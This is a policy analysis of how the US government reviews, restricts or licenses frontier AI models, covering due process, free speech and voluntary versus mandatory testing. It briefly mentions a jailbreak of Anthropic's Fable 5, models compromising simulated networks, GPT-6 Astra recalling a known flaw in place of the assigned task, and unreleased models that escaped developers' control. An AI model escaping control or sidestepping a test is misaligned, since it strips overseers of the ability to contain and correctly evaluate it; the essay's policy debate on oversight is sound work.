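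The D.C. Circuit could review the procedure behind Obama's decision but not his judgment about national security. It held that the government should have told Ralls of the decision, shown it the unclassified evidence behind it and let it respond. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up these rights by closing the deal without first seeking CFIUS review. By analogy, an AI developer that declines voluntary review should not lose its right to a fair process if the government later acts against its model.

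The precedent applies well to the June 12 letter. Lutnick gave no facts, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. If the evidence was Amazon's report on the jailbreak, at least part of it was probably unclassified. With the report and a day or two to respond, Anthropic could have argued before the shutdown, instead of weeks later, that eight other models could write the same attack code. Officials might still have disagreed, but they would have had to explain why.

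The government's best answer is urgency, because the Constitution allows officials to act before hearing objections in an emergency. In the supply chain case, the California judge found that the Pentagon had not shown any urgency that could excuse skipping notice. The Commerce Department could make a stronger argument about a jailbreak that anyone might copy over a weekend. That argument would justify a brief shutdown without a hearing, but not a shutdown lasting 18 days.

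*Ralls* would help a developer much less against a designation based on classified tests. A designation by itself takes nothing from the developer, so due process may not apply until an agency uses it to restrict a model. Even then, the unclassified file could be nearly empty if the tasks, the threshold and the score are all classified.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in a 2012 case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of using secret evidence, for instance by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. For an AI model, a summary might include the finding that the model took over a simulated company network in nine of 12 attempts with its safeguards off. The developer could then run similar tests itself.

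A cleared lawyer would also need a cleared technical expert. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that a misconfigured router had helped the models in its Zero Energy test. Few lawyers would find a similar fault in the records of a classified test.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This resembles a property claim. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable claim in 1980, after the government withdrew a nursing home's certification and the residents sought a hearing because they would have to move. The Court held that they had no constitutional right to a hearing, since the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Most of Fable 5's American customers were in the same position. A rival that officials leave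 out of an early-access programme has an even weaker claim, because it never had a right to the model.

### Whether weights and answers are speech

Free speech law matters most for mandatory review, since a licensing law would forbid a release that the Constitution might protect. In the closest case, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him that he needed an export licence. A district court agreed that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel upheld that ruling in 1999 but, as Mark and Scher note, distinguished source code from object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. They add that the case sets no binding precedent. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

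Model weights look more like object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. An essay in Lawfare similarly defends restrictions on dangerous weights because such laws target what the weights do rather than what they express. Another Lawfare essay contends instead that language models are a form of "pure speech", since they are models of expressive activity, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show a compelling reason for a restriction and prove that it went no further than necessary.

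The argument about a model's answers is different, because people can read them. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, considers them speech and thinks letting the government decide what AI may say would be clearly worse. Salib replies that an answer may contain ideas that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or endorsed, so it has no protected speaker. He still thinks answers have some protection, because a rule about them can burden the people who want to read them, much as a rule about loudspeakers burdens people who want to be heard. Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to protect text that people use a model to write, without giving the model its own rights.

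Rozenshtein's view of weights is more convincing, because people don't read a model's weights to learn what its developer thinks. Salib's point about readers matters more for a closed model. If a regulator blocks a model because it can write attack code, the public also loses the model's help with essays, legal research and political arguments. Even under a fairly lenient standard, a court could ask why a filter on hacking requests would not have been enough. A regulator that refused approval because it disliked the political content of a model's answers would almost certainly lose in court.

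### Film censors and AI regulators

An order that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set the rules for schemes that license speech in advance. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

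The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it. The court must then rule promptly.

In 1971 the Court read the law on allegedly obscene imports as giving the government 14 days after a customs seizure to start a court case and the court 60 days to finish it. A comparable limit for AI would allow a delay of up to 74 days, almost as long as GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest model. The panel in Bernstein's case applied *Freedman* to export licences and found the safeguards inadequate, partly because an applicant could not get a court to review a refusal. Export law still limits such review.

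Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody knows whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that Congress should still build free speech protections into any law licensing them. If the Supreme Court later decided that weights are speech, a law with *Freedman*'s safeguards would be much more likely to survive.

People who see weights as machine instructions can object that the insurance is unnecessary. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in parks without requiring all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. A licence that depends only on a model's hacking ability arguably works the same way. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably allow licensing even if models do have some protection, and that due process would cause few problems. But they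 advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

A short deadline and a prompt court ruling are worth having whether or not weights are speech. Deciding who should bear the burden of proof is harder. A developer could never fully meet it, because no number of failed attacks proves a model safe. If the government has to prove danger, a few successful attacks under realistic conditions could be enough. But a dangerous model would then go on sale whenever the testers ran out of time or lacked a hard enough test. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge extend the deadline once, if the regulator shows what it still has to test.

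### A minimum procedure

After the June shutdown, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the "total lack of rules" for turning off a model. Rozenshtein called the Commerce Department's action a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to set standards and a process.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) has the most detailed proposal. An independent agency would review models for 30 days before release and give its findings in writing. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to produce a full written decision, with independent confirmation of the evidence. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed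 a deadline.

Rasser would also match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a serious threat could justify restricting access. Fable 5 would have needed a patch if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right, and an emergency order if David Sacks's was. Rasser's approach would have required someone to check which account was right.

The weak point is the 72 hours before any order. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British institute's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours, so an attacker with a model that good could finish four break-ins in a row before the agency acted. It would be safer to let the agency restrict the model immediately, for up to 72 hours, while it checks the claim. If each day offline costs the developer $5 million in sales (an invented figure), a three-day restriction over a false alarm would cost $15 million,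 compared with $90 million for an 18-day shutdown.

Each kind of review needs somewhat different safeguards.

| | Voluntary review | Emergency restriction | Compulsory approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published criteria** | Which abilities trigger review | How serious and likely the harm must be | What a model must do to pass |
| **Written reasons** | Summary of the findings for the developer | Basic facts with the order, full findings within 30 days | Full findings with any refusal |
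| **Deadline** | Fixed start and end dates | Lapses after 72 hours unless testers confirm the threat | Fixed, with one extension by a judge |
| **Cleared advocate** | Developer's own cleared staff | On call, with a technical expert | Available for every refusal |
| **Judicial review** | If officials back a request with a threat | Within days | Within weeks, with the burden on the government |

Voluntary review needs the fewest procedural protections, because a developer that disagrees with the testers can release its model anyway. It still needs a written record of any request to delay a release or exclude a customer, stating who made the request, why, and that the company may refuse. This record would not harm officials who have made no threat, and it would give a company that was threatened evidence to use in court.

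The agencies could adopt everything in the voluntary column now, under the existing order. They could also give reasons and set time limits when they use export controls. But only Congress can end those controls' exemption from ordinary court review. A new agency would need far more people than CAISI, which according to Rasser has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

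## What each approach gains and gives up

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They disagreed about how much power the government should have over the result. Meta and several policy institutes reject mandatory review.

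### The case for keeping review voluntary

Voluntary review can start without waiting for Congress. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument in May 2026, before Trump signed the order. Loesel wanted the government to keep using CAISI, which was already testing models by agreement. He cited a proposal by the analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would give officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response without a new law.

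Events since then support the point about speed. Agencies finished the framework 60 days after Trump signed the order, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not apply until 18 months after enactment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits on September 29. But the pledge is only "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

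Testers can also replace a voluntary test as soon as it becomes too easy for models. Congress would already need to amend a statute that named AISI's Zero Energy range as its standard, because two OpenAI models have beaten the range. Congress can avoid most of this problem by letting an agency choose the tests, although the agency would normally have to publish changes to its rules and take public comments.

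Flexible terms appeal less to the companies that have to meet them. In an essay the Foundation for American Innovation posted in June, Ball complained that the order had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. The foundation is open to some regulation, however, since its newsletter supports the FRONTIER Act's private auditors.

The third argument for voluntary review is that it encourages candour. A developer may tell testers more if they can't use the information to stop a launch. A law can require a company to answer questions, but testers don't always know what to ask. OpenAI, for example, worked out that GPT-6 Astra had recalled a published flaw instead of exploiting the one it was given. A government tester without OpenAI's records might have missed this.

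### The December 2026 cryptography warning

In a recent example of candour, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

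On December 2 the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster because of what AI companies had told it in private. The public did not yet know where the information came from. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

A mandatory test before release might not have produced this warning. Such a test measures how a model performs on tasks the testers have chosen, whereas here the developers' own researchers found something and decided to report it. A law could require companies to report such discoveries, but Congress would have to anticipate them when writing it.

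Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with government testers since 2024, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a company that would rather avoid the government would act. If another developer has found the same weaknesses and kept quiet, the public wouldn't know.

Reporting also carried relatively little commercial risk for the two companies, because the weaknesses were in mathematics that everyone uses and not in a product that either of them sells. By contrast, a developer that tells officials its new model is too dangerous to release could lose months of sales. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was delaying Astra. This is better evidence of candour about a company's own product, but OpenAI had already decided on the delay.

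The companies also didn't disclose the weaknesses in a purely voluntary setting. The Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models off the market less than six months earlier, so the companies may have come forward partly to stay on good terms with officials. If so, the threat of compulsion can encourage candour as well as discourage it. Outsiders also can't check how promptly the companies acted, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates when they found the weaknesses.

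The public announcement went less smoothly than the private one. Earlier that week, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, an attack it says is unrelated. On the day of the NSA's urgent call, the government said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. The companies and the White House coordinated their statements on December 5 to avoid a repeat. An agreed procedure for such announcements might have helped, and agencies could write one with or without a law on testing.

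### The case for a legal duty

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that a safety regime exists to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". She means a laboratory that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or cooperates today and changes its mind later. Even the companies with the best records could change their minds. OpenAI let the government review GPT-6 Astra, but nothing obliges a future chief executive to do the same after poor quarterly results.

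In its September letter to the Senate, ARI argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about unreleased models that escaped their control. This complaint is directly relevant to the argument from candour, although Anthropic and OpenAI did disclose their July break-ins.

A mandate would also apply the same rule to everyone. Under voluntary review, a careful developer can lose a month of sales while a competitor skips the review and launches. This helps explain why some developers have asked for regulation. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that faster AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asks for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI has also endorsed a plan to require outside audits, according to CBS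 News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Finally, a company could challenge a formal refusal in court more easily than an informal request from the White House, but only if a statute allowed such challenges. Export law mostly does not.

Rosenblat accepts that drug approval is an imperfect template for AI in general, but she thinks hacking is the exception. She argues that a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, so the NSA's benchmark could support a mandate, and the remaining obstacle is political. She is right that a model's hacking ability is easier to measure than its ability to help with a biological weapon. But a mandate would still need a passing score, and a benchmark can't determine what that score should be.

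### How much danger each approach catches

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *S* be the share of dangerous models that developers submit for testing, weighted by how much harm each model could do. Let *T* be the chance that testing detects the danger. The share of the danger that review catches is

*D* = *S* × *T*

Suppose the developers who volunteer account for 80% of the danger, and testers with their full cooperation detect 60% of it. Under a mandate, every developer submits its models, but some tell testers only what the law requires, and detection falls to 50%. With these invented numbers, testers detect almost the same share of the total danger under both approaches, 48% with voluntary review (0.8 × 0.6) and 50% with mandatory review (1.0 × 0.5).

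The result changes if the riskiest developer stays out. Suppose ten developers have one dangerous model each. Nine are careful, and each of their models accounts for 5% of the danger. The tenth has weak safeguards, and its model accounts for the other 55%. If only the tenth refuses review, officials can truthfully say that 90% of the models were tested, but *S* is only 0.45.

| Assumption | Voluntary review | Mandatory review |
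|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Riskiest developer stays out if it can | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Compulsion makes companies share even less | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 |

If a mandate brings in every model, it catches more danger as long as

*T*ₘ > *S*ᵥ × *T*ᵥ

where *m* stands for mandatory and *v* for voluntary. In the starting case, detection can fall from 60% to 48% before the mandate does worse. If the riskiest developer would otherwise stay out, detection can fall all the way to 27%.

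Nobody outside the government has the data to estimate these numbers for real models. The leading developers reportedly take part, which suggests a high *S*, but careful companies have the least to lose by joining, so the models left out may be worse than average. Compulsion also may not lower *T*. A law could require developers to provide their own test records and a version of the model without refusals, which would improve testing of models from any company that now offers less.

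Foreign models reduce the share of the danger that either approach catches. If unreviewed models from abroad account for 20% of the danger, voluntary review in the starting case catches 38.4% of the total (0.8 × 0.48) and a mandate catches 40% (0.8 × 0.50). But if the mandate's delays push customers towards foreign models and those models' share of the danger rises to 25%, the mandate catches only 37.5% (0.75 × 0.50).

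### The price of waiting

Detecting risks also has to be worth delaying releases. Suppose developers finish ten models a year and lose $5 million in sales for each day a model is delayed, so a 30-day review costs $150 million per model. In the starting case, where the models are equally dangerous, developers volunteer eight for review and lose $1.2 billion a year, while a mandate covers all ten and costs $1.5 billion.

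The mandate costs $300 million more than voluntary review and raises detection by two percentage points, so it is worth the extra money only if the ten models would otherwise cause more than $15 billion in expected harm ($300 million / 0.02). If only the riskiest developer would stay out of voluntary review, the mandate costs $150 million more and raises detection by 23 points, so it is worth the extra money once the expected harm exceeds about $650 million.

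These figures depend heavily on how quickly the agency works. If compulsory review takes 90 days while voluntary review still takes 30, the mandate costs $4.5 billion a year. The expected harm needed to justify it rises to $165 billion in the starting case and to about $13.7 billion if the riskiest developer would stay out of voluntary review.

The calculation treats every lost sale as a loss to society, although some customers will buy later or from a competitor. It leaves out what defenders lose when they have to wait for a better tool. It also assumes that a danger does no harm once testers have found it, which is optimistic if the developer can release the model anyway.

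### Capture, political abuse and rivals abroad

Large companies can shape either kind of review to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal would exempt most potential challengers because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Lehane likewise wants to regulate only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories.

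These limits answer much of the complaint about start-ups, but they don't stop the regulated companies from influencing the tests. Google's plan gives industry a particularly large role, since developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and the government supervises. Large companies can also influence voluntary review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft framework, while the White House left most smaller developers out of its meetings.

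Loesel and the Center for American Progress both fear that officials could abuse federal review for political ends. Loesel warns that an agency that can keep a developer from earning revenue can extract concessions, and that a later administration will inherit this power, so Loesel wants Congress and the White House to avoid creating it. The Center imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It wants Congress to write limits into law.

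Events since May favour the Center's remedy. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 and removed Fable 5 without a licensing law, so declining to pass one did not stop them from controlling releases. Loesel's supporters could fairly answer that the June letter to Anthropic was open to legal challenge, whereas a valid licensing law would make it much easier for an official with bad motives to defend refusing a license.

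The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another free-market group, worries about abuse within the voluntary scheme. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, CEI analyst Wayne Crews praises the order for rejecting licensing but is wary of the government's role in choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a remedy that needs no legislation, in which NIST would publish criteria based on an organisation's function so that a company could see whether it qualified. The Federation would keep review voluntary and add independent assessors to check the NSA's work. In the model, better checking would raise *T* but leave *S* unchanged.

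Meta's main objection is foreign competition. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). If the lead were four months, a 30-day delay would use up a quarter of it. Repeated delays would not necessarily add up, because a developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. In that case, four releases a year, each 30 days late, would leave the company 30 days behind its original schedule, not 120. The lead would shrink further only if lost sales or diverted staff also slowed research.

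### Where the AI companies stand

The table is based mainly on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues. Microsoft's position comes from a 2023 document and may have changed.

| Company | What it proposes | Government power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing by independent evaluators | Yes, with limits |
| OpenAI | Compulsory testing by CAISI | No |
| Google | Developers certify major new models to an industry-funded body | No discretionary power |
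| Microsoft | A licence to deploy a model | Yes |
| Meta | Government access during training, no review before release | None proposed |

Meta's idea would give the government partly trained models and help from company engineers during training. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability earlier than under the June order, possibly before the company's own staff had used the finished model. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that appear later, so an early test could not replace a test of the finished model.

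### Designs between the two

A law can require testing without giving the testers a veto over release. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, once CAISI has enough staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend fixes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation.

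Compulsory testing without a veto includes the company that would stay out of a voluntary program and gives officials less power to abuse. But a company may ignore the findings. If developers act on 90% of the dangers that testers report, this design prevents 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the danger, compared with 0.50 if the government can always require a repair. Voluntary review has the same problem, and its figure would fall from 0.48 to about 0.43.

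Publishing a review's findings puts some pressure on the developer. A bank is unlikely to buy a model after CAISI has reported that its safeguards fail, and a victim's lawyers would quote the report in court. That may be enough for ordinary faults. In an emergency, though, officials without the power to block a model would probably use export controls again. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts OpenAI's evaluator, which can't stop a release, with Anthropic's plan to let the government block one.

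The government could also keep filing voluntary and promise a CFIUS-style safe harbour for models that officials have cleared. If the promise raised the share of the danger covered by participating models from 80% to 90%, and detection stayed at 60%, review would catch 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the danger, more than the mandate catches in the starting case. But a developer that stays out because it expects to fail the tests would gain nothing from the promise, and *S* could remain at 0.45.

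Anthropic and OpenAI both oppose broad safe harbours from liability. A promise that the government won't suddenly withdraw a model is a different protection, and a developer that had one could still be liable to a hospital that the model harms.

The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, which would let the government act on a danger that the developer ignores. The Center wants court review and its other proposed protections to apply whichever law officials use, including export controls. But officials would still need a way to find dangerous models, so the power works best alongside a duty to submit models for testing.

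Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) details one version of that combination. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, and an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. The agency could act if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe or if the developer had given the evaluator too little time or access. Being able to act on inadequate time or access would discourage companies from sharing as little as possible.

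Anthropic lists several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue before it could impose a fine or block a release. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could restrict a model before suing, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them. On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models without going to court.
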